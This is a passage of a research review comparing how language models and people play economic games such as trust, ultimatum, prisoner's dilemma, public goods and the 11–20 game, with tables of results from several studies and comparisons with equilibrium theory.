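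‖w_E v_E + w_I v_I + w_S v_S − v_people‖²

where each v lists how often that group chose Left in the six games. The best mixtures were 51–56% self-interested, 37–49% efficient and at most 10% fairness-minded.

Horton and colleagues then tested these mixtures on two-stage games they had not used to set the shares. The mean squared error against human choices was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without instructions. The typical error therefore fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31, which is still large.

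In the ultimatum game, the most humanlike result came from asking about other people. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, introduced what they call a Turing Experiment, in which a model simulates a whole sample of participants. Their program varied the participant's title and surname (Ms Olson, for instance), described the offer, and had the model complete the record with the participant's decision. They took the probabilities that the model gave to the valid answers and rescaled them to sum to one:

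P(accept) = p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(reject)]

The denominator shows how often the model would give a valid answer. Aher and colleagues reworded their prompts until this value was close to one, and only then looked at the simulated participants' decisions. This kept them from choosing the wording that gave the most humanlike result.

Aher and colleagues ran several GPT models of different sizes, and the larger ones simulated people better. Cera Palatsi and colleagues report that text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model, responded to ultimatum game offers roughly as people do. It rejected offers below 10% of the sum and mostly accepted offers of half or more, with acceptance rising gradually in between. However, the model may have been recalling published results. Aher and colleagues wrote new versions of their three other experiments to guard against this, but not of the ultimatum game.

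In one of those other experiments, they found a failure they call "hyper-accuracy". They asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. People's guesses would vary widely, but most of the participants simulated with ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave exactly the right answer, 660 degrees Celsius. Earlier GPT models did not do this, and Aher and colleagues suspect the cause is post-training meant to make models truthful. If so, post-training can make a model more useful but worse at imitating people. The same tendency might lead a model to give the textbook answer in a game, although this experiment didn't test that.

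### Trusting another player

In a 2024 PNAS paper, Mei and colleagues gave language models a behavioural Turing test, which compared a model's individual choices with individual human choices in the same games. As Cera Palatsi and colleagues summarise the results, GPT-4 passed in most games. It cooperated more than the median person in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, its play differed detectably from people's. It was more trusting and generous, and it never made the purely selfish choice of sending nothing, which people often made.

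People's choices also varied much more than the model's. A test that compares one choice at a time can miss this difference, because a player who always does something typical will usually pass for a person, even though a thousand copies of that player would show far less variation than a thousand people.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, tried to create variety by giving each model 53 personas. GPT-4 wrote the personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. The models included GPT-4, several GPT-3.5 versions, and Llama 2 and Vicuna models of different sizes. In the trust game, senders started with $10, and whatever they sent was tripled, as usual. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.9, compared with $6.0 for people in an earlier experiment.

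The researchers then removed the receiver's option to return money, turning the trust game into a dictator game with tripled gifts. People sent $2.4 less, an average of $3.6, while GPT-4 sent only $0.6 less, an average of $6.3. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. GPT-4's reduction was in the same direction as people's, but it was a quarter of the size and only just statistically significant. Most of what GPT-4 sent can't have depended on getting something back. Perhaps it favored the larger total that tripling produced, as GPT-4o favored larger totals in Horton's games.

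Two further variants tested how the models dealt with risk. In one, a sender who refuses to trust leaves both players with $10. If the sender trusts and the other player honours that trust, both get $15, but otherwise the sender gets $8 and the other player $22. With p as the probability that the other player honours it, trusting is worth

15p + 8(1 − p)

to the sender, which exceeds 10 once p is above about 29%. GPT-4 trusted more often as p rose and followed the human curve more closely than the other models did. Like most changes in incentives, this one doesn't separate the two reference classes.

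In the other, more informative variant, the sender chose between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of a better outcome, which depended either on a gamble or on another player's decision. To someone interested only in their own money, these are the same choice. Yet 54% of people took the chance when it depended on a person, and only 29% when it was a gamble. GPT-4 took it 72% and 21% of the time. The change in description therefore shifted GPT-4's choices in the same direction as people's but about twice as much, even though its own payoff was unchanged. Most of the other models also preferred to rely on a person.

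Most models also sent more when Xie and colleagues described the receiver as human than as a language agent. With Vicuna-33b, the average rose by $0.40 for a human and fell by $0.84 for an agent. Johnson and Mislin found that people also send less to a simulated counterpart. If language agents share this tendency, experiments that present the partner as human will overstate how much a model trusts other agents.

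All these agents had been given human biographies, so their trust might have come from the role. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) also tested models without personas. They used the public chatbots ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Each model played both sides of a trust game 600 to 700 times, with 30 games in each request. Both players started with 12 points, and the sender could pass on 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, which then tripled. The comparison group was 82 women from an earlier laboratory experiment on testosterone.

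The models and the women all sent about half of the 12 points on average. Picking one of the four amounts at random would also give that average, but the models' choices varied too little to be random. Random picking would give a standard deviation of 0.37, as a share of the 12 points. The women's standard deviation was twice that of each model, and shares between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so each model's can't have been much above 0.25.

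Receivers differed more. The women returned 17% of the points they held, and the models returned 23–32%. If a sender passes on 8 points, the receiver holds 36. The sender then gets back about 6 points at the women's rate, a loss of 2, and between 8 and 11.5 at the models' rates. A sender would therefore usually have gained points by trusting one of these models, but not by trusting the average woman in the sample.

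In an experiment by Ou and colleagues, changing the persona in the prompt had roughly 2 to 2.5 times the effect of changing the model. When told to play selfishly, ChatGPT-4 sent 23% and Claude 20%, but Bard still sent 49%. As receivers given the same instruction, Claude returned nothing and ChatGPT-4 returned 7%. When told to be unselfish, the three models sent between 66% and 87%. Leaving the prompt out of a forecast could therefore cause a larger error than leaving out the model.

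The resemblance weakened when the same partners played six rounds. People sent and returned more than in the one-shot game, but of the three models only Claude did both. ChatGPT-4 sent about the same as before and returned 51% in the first round, compared with 34% for people, while Bard and Claude returned 17–21%. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. The models did not, and Claude tended to send less after a generous return. When the researchers added a die roll that could end the game early, even Claude's increase over the one-shot game disappeared.

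Self-interest doesn't explain why repeating the game made no difference to how the models played. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) notes that the equilibrium is still to send nothing when the number of rounds is fixed, but the models sent half.

### A comparison across 121 games

Cera Palatsi and colleagues compared language models with people across 121 two-player games, a more demanding test than a single game, where a model can match people by luck. More than 500 people had played these games on tablets at a games festival in Barcelona in December 2014, competing against random opponents for lottery tickets. Each game lasted one round, and both players chose at the same time.

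The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was always 10, and the punishment for mutual defection, P, was always 5. The lone cooperator's payoff, S, took 11 values from 0 to 10, and the lone defector's payoff, T, took 11 values from 5 to 15, which gives 121 games. They include prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts, snowdrift games and harmony games. In a snowdrift game, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In a harmony game, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does.

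The researchers who ran the human experiment had sorted the players into five types. Optimists (20% of the sample) want a chance at the best outcome, so they cooperate if R is above T. Pessimists (21%) want to avoid the worst outcome, so they cooperate if S is above P. Envious players (30%) cooperate only if S is at least T, so that they can't end up behind. Trustful players (17%) always cooperate, and the remaining 12% follow no consistent rule. The last column of the table adds up these shares, assuming players without a rule cooperate half the time.

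| Game | Payoffs | Equilibrium benchmark | Cooperation implied by the five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | S < 5, T > 10 | 0% | 23% |
| Stag hunt | S < 5, T < 10 | All or nothing, depending on S and T | 43% |
| Snowdrift | S > 5, T > 10 | A mixture | 44% |
| Harmony, S below T | S > 5, T < 10 | 100% | 64% |
| Harmony, S at least T | S > 5, T < 10 | 100% | 94% |

Averaged over all 121 games, these rules imply 47% cooperation, close to the 48% the experimenters observed. The contrast with equilibrium theory is clearest in the harmony games, where a player who wants points should always cooperate. Envious players defect in the harmony games where a lone cooperator would earn less than the other player.

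Cera Palatsi and colleagues computed their equilibrium benchmark with the replicator equation, starting each population with half its members cooperating. The starting share matters in the stag hunt, which has one equilibrium where everyone cooperates and another where everyone defects. With half cooperating at the start, the population ends up cooperating if T is less than S + 5. The benchmark is therefore also a forecast of where payoff-biased imitation would lead.

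They tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran each game 20 times per model. The prompt gave the models no persona, called the options A and B, and avoided words such as "cooperate" and "opponent". To compare two players' cooperation rates, a and b, over the games g, the researchers used the mean squared difference:

error = (1/121) Σ (a_g − b_g)²

An error of zero means the rates are identical in every game. The second measure, Pearson's correlation r, shows whether two players cooperate more in the same games. It equals 1 if one player's rates rise in a straight line with the other's, even if one player cooperates much more overall. The correlation therefore measures only how the players respond to payoffs, while the error also reflects how much they cooperate overall.

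| Player | Average cooperation | Error against people | r with people | Error against equilibrium | r with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – | – | 0.096 | 0.78 |
| Llama | 0.40 | 0.031 | 0.89 | 0.089 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 0.72 | 0.091 | 0.70 | 0.182 | 0.60 |
| Qwen | 0.57 | 0.065 | 0.79 | 0.036 | 0.93 |
| Equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.096 | 0.78 | – | – |

Llama played most like people, and Qwen played closest to equilibrium. Using Llama to predict people gives a typical error of about 18 percentage points (the square root of the squared error), compared with 31 for equilibrium theory. Some of Llama's error is probably noise, since running each game only 20 times can add as much as 0.0125 to the squared error.

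The averages alone would be misleading. Equilibrium theory comes within two percentage points of people's average but has the largest error, because it predicts 0% or 100% in many games where people are divided. Mistral's error comes mainly from cooperating too much everywhere. The error equals the squared gap between two players' averages plus a remainder due to differences in pattern, and for Mistral the squared gap is about 0.059, nearly two-thirds of the total.

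### How much of the match came from the procedure

Llama's resemblance to people depended heavily on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked for a single letter, its cooperation looked almost random. When they let it write a long answer, from which Qwen then extracted the choice, it began to cooperate more in the harmony games. Next they added instructions to reason in steps, and a pattern emerged, with more cooperation where S was at least T and less where T was above R. Finally, Qwen checked each answer for mistakes in arithmetic or logic, and the model replayed the game if it failed. Only then did the results closely match the human data. (If replaying stopped helping, the researchers switched off the check for the games concerned. No more than a quarter of the answers in any game got through this way.)

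These steps were justified because an answer based on a misreading of the payoffs is little evidence of how a model deals with a dilemma. The researchers chose the version of the reasoning prompt, and later of the check, that produced the most cooperation where S was at least T. They regarded cooperation as the only sensible choice there, so they were in effect testing comprehension. The procedure didn't force every model into a human pattern, since Qwen's choices under it were close to equilibrium.

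But the games used for this tuning are also the ones where human cooperation stands out most, which makes Llama's match with people on them less impressive. The reasoning steps may also have helped. They had the model group the outcomes by its own choice, A or B, and compare the payoffs within each group. This draws attention to each option's best and worst results, which the optimists and pessimists among the human players use to choose. Grouping the outcomes by the other player's choice would have made it easier to see that defection always has a higher payoff in a prisoner's dilemma.

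The check may have been biased in the opposite direction, because its prompt included three examples of good reasoning that all end by choosing the option that pays more whatever the other player does. In one example, that option is defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

The human players had no such help, and nobody discarded their choices when they got the arithmetic wrong. About one in eight followed no rule that the experimenters could identify. The models also read different instructions. In early tests they had defected in harmony games just to beat the other player, so the researchers told them that the difference in points had no effect on the prize. This removed behaviour that closely resembles that of the envious players, the largest human group.

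Cera Palatsi and colleagues showed that Llama can reproduce average human cooperation across many games under a particular procedure, but an agent that had to act on its first answer would have behaved very differently from the published results. Their claim to predict human cooperation is still untested. They had Llama play 320 further games with new payoffs and preregistered a human experiment, but nobody had run it when they published.

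### Level and response

The next table compares the main findings with what each body of research would have predicted. As before, learners and equilibrium players care only about their own payoffs.

| Finding | Level or response | Would human data have predicted it? | Would MARL or equilibrium theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most models prefer the larger total in dictator games (Horton and colleagues) | Level | No, people are divided | No, they predict the larger payoff for oneself |
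| A model expects people to refuse very low offers (Aher and colleagues) | Level | Yes | Only for learners still in training |
| Senders pass on half or more (Xie and colleagues; Ou and colleagues) | Level | Yes, roughly | No, trained learners and equilibrium players send nothing |
| GPT-4 sends slightly less when nothing can come back (Xie and colleagues) | Response | Yes, but a drop four times as large | No, they predict zero in both games |
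| GPT-4 trusts more as the odds improve (Xie and colleagues) | Response | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 prefers relying on a person to an equal gamble (Xie and colleagues) | Response | Yes, but about half as strongly | No |
| Llama's pattern across 121 games (Cera Palatsi and colleagues) | Both | Yes, closely | Partly |
| Qwen's pattern across 121 games (Cera Palatsi and colleagues) | Both | Partly | Yes, closely |

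Human data did clearly better at predicting the level of trust. Its errors were mostly underestimates, since GPT-4 and the chatbots tended to be more generous than people. Raising forecasts above the human averages would usually have made them more accurate, though not for Llama, which cooperated 40% of the time across the 121 games.

The evidence on response is more mixed because the two forecasts often agree. Equilibrium predictions correlate at 0.78 with people's choices across the 121 games, so a model that follows one can also look fairly similar to the other. The harmony games where S is below T distinguish the forecasts better, because a payoff learner should always cooperate there and many people don't. Llama, like people, cooperated less in those games than in the other harmony games, but the grid includes only six games where S is below T in this category.

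Qwen's play fits MARL and equilibrium theory equally well, since simple learners trained on these payoffs would probably end up near the equilibrium prediction. It also suggests that language agents should not be treated as a single class. Qwen and Llama were similar in size, came out in the same year and received the same prompts, yet human data predicted Llama's play better than equilibrium theory did, while the reverse was true for Qwen.

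## One-shot games with reasoning models and newer models

Language models that reason at length before answering often defect in games where earlier models cooperated. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) first showed this within a single model, GPT-4o, which played a public goods game in a group of four. Each player had 100 points and either contributed them all or kept them. The game doubled the contributions and split them equally, so each point a player contributed returned half a point to that player. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and answer again also cut cooperation by more than half.

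The reasoning steps were not neutral, however. GPT-4o wrote them itself, and in one trial the last of its five steps included ensuring self-interest. A request to reconsider may also have suggested that the first answer was wrong.

Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning, running each game 100 times per model. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player either keeps 100 points or gives them to a partner, who receives double. The prompts explained the rules but didn't give the models a goal, such as earning as many points as possible.

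| Model | Average share given in the dictator game | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
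| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, none of these models cooperated at a rate within the human range of 20–50%. In the dictator game, reasoning brought the models closer to people, who give 28% on average, whereas a trained independent learner would give nothing. Under very similar prompts, R1 played the equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma and matched the human average in the dictator game. This may be because textbooks present defection as the answer to the prisoner's dilemma, while most writing on the dictator game reports how much people give. R1's gifts varied less than people's, with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, while about a third of human dictators give nothing.

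The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses the same model with extended thinking on and off. Turning thinking on lowered cooperation by only 4 to 6 points. GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how long they reason, so training may explain part of the much larger gap in their cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without built-in reasoning.

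Further training on preferences or reward doesn't always make models more selfish in a single decision. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared successive training stages in seven families of small open models. After this further training, models contributed 9 percentage points more, on average, in a one-shot public goods game than they did after training on written examples alone. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated 2 points less.

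### Punishment

Li and Shirado also tested whether models would give up points to punish. In the ultimatum game, each model named the smallest offer it would accept. In second-party punishment, the model was told that it had given its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. It could spend 6 points to take 30 from the partner. Third-party punishment offered the same option against a player who had taken points from someone else.

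| Model | Smallest acceptable ultimatum offer | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 7% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 8% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 22% | 79% | 100% |

Reasoning reduced punishment in all three games for the OpenAI and Gemini models. For DeepSeek and Claude, it reduced second-party punishment but increased third-party punishment and raised the smallest offer the models would accept.

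R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, yet it usually paid to punish others. A player who wants only points would never do that in a one-shot game. People also punish free-riders at their own expense, so human data predict this part of R1's behaviour better than MARL or equilibrium theory does. Testing R1 only on the prisoner's dilemma would not have revealed its willingness to punish.

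### Whether people become less generous when they think

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 paper by Rand, Greene and Nowak. In that paper, people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to cooperate. Rand and his colleagues concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect. If that were true, human experiments would have predicted the effect of reasoning on language models.

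The human evidence is much weaker than this suggests. In a registered replication by Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017), 21 research teams committed to a method and analysis in advance, then told some participants to decide quickly and others to wait. Across all participants, the two groups' contributions differed by less than half a percentage point. Among those who obeyed the time limits, the hurried group gave about 10 percentage points more. But many people missed the deadline, and those who met it may have been more cooperative to begin with.

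Rand defended the original idea in a 2016 meta-analysis, but Capraro and Cococcioni reported the same year that extreme time pressure makes people more self-regarding.

Even if real, a 10-point effect would be much smaller than the 76-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 in the public goods game. Human data were therefore at best a weak guide to how reasoning would affect cooperation. Equilibrium theory was a better guide for the two dilemmas, because a player who compares the payoffs carefully will see that defecting always earns more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports less cooperation from reasoning models in repeated public goods games.

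### Instructed and default selfishness

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that newer models defected whether they reasoned or not. They used four games with these payoffs:

| Game | Everyone cooperates | Everyone defects | One player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 each | 1 each | Defector 3, cooperator 0 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 each | 2 each | Naming 4 against 5 earns 6, leaving the other with 2 |
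| Trust game | 10 each | 4 each | A receiver who keeps everything gets 20, the sender 0 |
| Public goods game, three players | 1.5 each | 1 each | Free-rider 2, contributors 1 each |

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other, which leads both down to 2.

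Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, running Gemini both with and without reasoning. Every model except GPT-4o consistently defected in all four games, usually 100% of the time. The researchers suspect that even models without built-in reasoning now learn from text that reasoning models wrote.

But every prompt told the model to maximise its total points. Tewolde and colleagues included this instruction because the games are true dilemmas only if the payoffs capture everything the players care about. A model that defects may therefore just be following the instruction. The results show that these models can find the selfish action and will take it when told to pursue points, and a company that tells its agent to maximise profit might well see the same behaviour. The results don't show what the models would do without such an instruction.

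GPT-4o played in both sets of experiments, so its results can be roughly compared. The two prisoner's dilemmas have the same payoffs once Li and Shirado's points are divided by 100, but GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of their trials and only about half the time in *CoopEval*. Both public goods games return half a unit for each unit contributed, but GPT-4o's contribution rate was 96% in Li and Shirado's game and about 20% in *CoopEval*'s. So the payoffs can't account for much of the difference.

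The instruction to maximise points is an obvious explanation, but the prompts also differed in other ways. Li and Shirado described the choice as giving or keeping points, while Tewolde and colleagues listed the payoffs of two actions with meaningless labels. Tewolde's team also asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and to report a probability for each action instead of choosing one. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always better and still randomised to "stay unpredictable". Repeating the experiment without the instruction to maximise points would show how much it mattered.

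Some models play selfishly even without such an instruction. The prompts in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas set no goal, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and both DeepSeek models defected at least 97% of the time. Claude 3.7 nearly always cooperated under the same prompt, so default behaviour differs greatly between developers' models.

Instructions do not always produce the intended play. The prompts in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) described the models as rational agents whose goal was to maximise their own payoff, and identified mutual defection as the Nash equilibrium. The paper still reports a tendency to cooperate that works against equilibrium play.

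In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a large Qwen3 model cooperated 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish. Grok 4.20 also cooperated more when told to be selfish, but the difference was smaller. This is probably because the crime story in the prompt left it unclear whether "cooperating" meant helping one's partner or the police. A researcher could easily mistake this confusion for a social preference.

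In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with the same instructions as human participants, which makes the comparison fairer. The last round resembles a one-shot game for a player who knows it is the last. In that round, the models ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection, so even recent reasoning models don't all defect when there are no later rounds to gain from.

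De Melo and colleagues also ran a harmony game, where cooperating always earns a player more than defecting. The reasoning models cooperated almost every time, but the older models without reasoning did not. This suggests that some of the older models' apparently humanlike choices came from misunderstanding the payoffs. Burton-Chellew and West used a similar test to argue that people contribute partly out of confusion.

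### The claim that models cooperate more than people

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) seems to contradict *CoopEval*. It reviews 15 studies that compared models with people and concludes that models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, fairness favors cooperation while the equilibrium is to defect, so this description could fit almost any difference from people. The only effect size Teo could verify came from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

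Teo also offers a theory of why people and models differ. It starts with the strategic baseline, the choice that standard theory recommends, and adds a correction δ for human departures from it:

human choice = strategic baseline + δ

model choice = strategic baseline

People need the correction because they can't carry out every calculation the theory requires. Teo argues that a model can skip those calculations in a well-known game because its training text already contains the solution. The model's correction should therefore be close to zero.

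Teo's own prisoner's dilemma figures contradict this. The theory predicts a correction near zero for GPT-3.5, but the baseline is 0% cooperation, so the correction is 65 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 37 for people. *CoopEval*'s results fit Teo's equation much better, although an instruction to maximise points would produce the same result without any retrieval from textbooks.

Teo might not accept GPT-3.5's cooperation as a refutation. The theory would fail if a model showed a humanlike correction under a neutral prompt, such as a correction that stayed stable when researchers reworded the game. Cooperation that changed with each rewording could come from patterns in the training text. That possibility makes the theory harder to reject, but researchers could test for it by running several neutral versions of the same game.

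To cover reasoning models, Teo uses a theory that counts how many steps ahead a player thinks. A player who expects others to act naively and chooses the best reply takes one step, and a player who chooses the best reply to a one-step player takes two. People usually take one or two. In *CoopEval*'s traveler's dilemma, a player who starts from 5 reaches 4 after one step, 3 after two and 2 after three, so more steps would bring a model closer to equilibrium than most people get. The number of steps can't explain why people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to anything the other player might do, so even one step leads to defection.

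Teo's review and *CoopEval* disagree, likely for several reasons. Most of the models in Teo's review are older, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Some of the studies in the review used repeated games, where cooperating can benefit even a selfish player. Tewolde and colleagues also told their models to maximise points.

Some recent work also finds models more cooperative than people, so a model's age alone can't explain all the results. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner but 29% when partners changed, which makes the game more like a series of one-shot encounters. The Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, and the Gemma and Falcon models stayed above 87%. No model's cooperation fell by more than 5 points when partners changed, compared with 28 for people. Predictions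 based on human data would therefore have been wrong about how much most models cooperated and how the models responded to changing partners.

### Mechanisms that make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* also tested mechanisms, which are additions to a game that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. One mechanism was repetition. The same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma above, always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player then earns 10 points on average, while always defecting earns 7.

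In the reputation setting, players changed partners after each round but could see a new partner's record. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, which can help a player judge whether a past defection was a justified response to another player's defection.

With mediation, players could let a mediator with published rules choose for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for the one who delegates if only one does. Delegating then never earns less than defecting independently, and it earns 2 instead of 1 if the other player also delegates.

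With contracts, players agreed on payments tied to their actions. For example, if anyone who defects must pay 2 points to the other player, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on the proposals. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

The results below are averaged over the four games and scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The right-hand column shows the results after the researchers simulated a process in which models with higher payoffs became more common. They did not run this simulation for reputation.

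| Mechanism | Equal mix of the six models | After selection for higher payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection reduced cooperation in the unmodified games, as the replicator equation predicts, because models such as GPT-4o lost points by cooperating with defectors. It increased cooperation when the games included repetition, mediation or contracts. Payoff-biased imitation can therefore spread either defection or cooperation among the same models, depending on the rules of the game.

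Equilibrium theory could not have predicted the ranking of the mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. But the proof doesn't rule out equilibria in which everyone defects, so it doesn't determine what players will do. MARL researchers had already used all four mechanisms to encourage cooperation. Contracts and mediation also worked well with language agents, but reputation worked much less well.

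The reputation results also conflict with some human evidence. One human experiment suggested that people give more when help comes back through others than when it comes directly from the person they helped. However, it tested whether people who receive help pass it on to someone else, not how they judge a partner's record. The models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one with no record, which is hard to reconcile with conditional cooperation. They also cooperated more under reputation when another round was less likely, even though that gives a selfish player less reason to protect a reputation.

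### Telling agents that they are alike

A single sentence about the other player can make models cooperate when they would otherwise defect. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the same one-shot prisoner's dilemma, again telling them to maximise their points. The models included DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, which are among the newest in any of the one-shot experiments and all came out before July 2026. All nine except GPT-4o defected essentially every time in the ordinary game.

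Kundu and colleagues then told each model that the other agent's decision-making was similar to its own by some percentage between 0 and 100. Six of the models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its choices, but went back to defecting at higher levels.

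The models' written reasoning suggests that many treated the percentage as the probability b that the other player would make the same choice. If the other player defects the rest of the time, cooperating earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more once b exceeds 50%. If the other player instead makes the opposite choice the rest of the time, defecting earns b + 3(1 − b) on average, and cooperating earns more only when b exceeds 75%. The observed switches to full cooperation are roughly in line with these two calculations.

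This reasoning treats one's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do, as in evidential decision theory. Under standard game theory, that evidence is no reason to cooperate, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. The models' cooperation was therefore compatible with selfish aims, though it departed from the Nash equilibrium. Ordinary independent learners don't predict this effect, since they aren't told the other player is similar and the payoffs stay the same. Human experiments are also of little use in predicting it, because people rarely play against near-copies of themselves.

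Some models also responded to similarity scores that carried no useful information. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted to scores based on random noise, such as how closely two sequences of coin tosses matched. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Similarity scores were less effective at producing cooperation in the public goods game, where each model faced more than one other player.

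## Tests of language models as substitutes for human subjects

Some social scientists hope to run experiments on "silicon subjects", language models used in place of human participants. Researchers have found many cases where this substitution fails, including in very simple games. These failures also weaken the case for forecasting language agents' behavior from human data, some more than others.

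### The 11–20 game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested eight models on a game that Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20.

Each request corresponds to a number of reasoning steps, as in the theory that Teo uses for reasoning models. Asking for 20 is level 0, asking for 19 (the best reply to 20) is level 1, asking for 18 is level 2, and so on. Of the 108 students in the original experiment, 32% asked for 17, 30% for 18, 12% for 19 and 6% for 20.

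No single request can be an equilibrium, because the other player could always gain by responding to it. In equilibrium, players randomise so that every request they use earns as much as the safe 20. If p(k) is the probability that a player asks for k, asking for k earns k + 20 × p(k + 1) on average. Setting this equal to 20 gives

p(k + 1) = (20 − k)/20

Players ask for 20 with a probability of 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each.

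Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each model in early 2024. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time. Most of the other models also asked for 19 or 20, but GPT-3.5 averaged 15.5, and its requests varied more than people's did. Against the students, a request for 19 would earn about 20.2 shekels on average and a request for 17 about 23, so GPT-4 wasn't playing a best reply to people. Claude 3 Sonnet asked for 20 almost every time in April 2024, but mostly for 19 when the researchers repeated the test in October.

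Arad and Rubinstein also designed two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 pays 17 plus any bonus, so going lower costs nothing extra. The share of people who asked for 19 rose from 12% in the basic game to 47% in the cycle version and 40% in the costless one. GPT-4 asked for 19 throughout. (Gao and colleagues write that people's choices in the costless version did not differ significantly from those in the basic game, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

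To compare the models' distribution of requests, q, with people's, p, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

It equals 0 if the distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap. The table shows how much closer various kinds of help brought two OpenAI models to people.

| Help given to the model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
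|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | 0.03 | 0.01 (GPT-4o) |

By the same formula, the equilibrium is about 0.17 from the students' behavior. Without help, the closest of the eight models scored 0.39, so the equilibrium described the students better than any of those models did.

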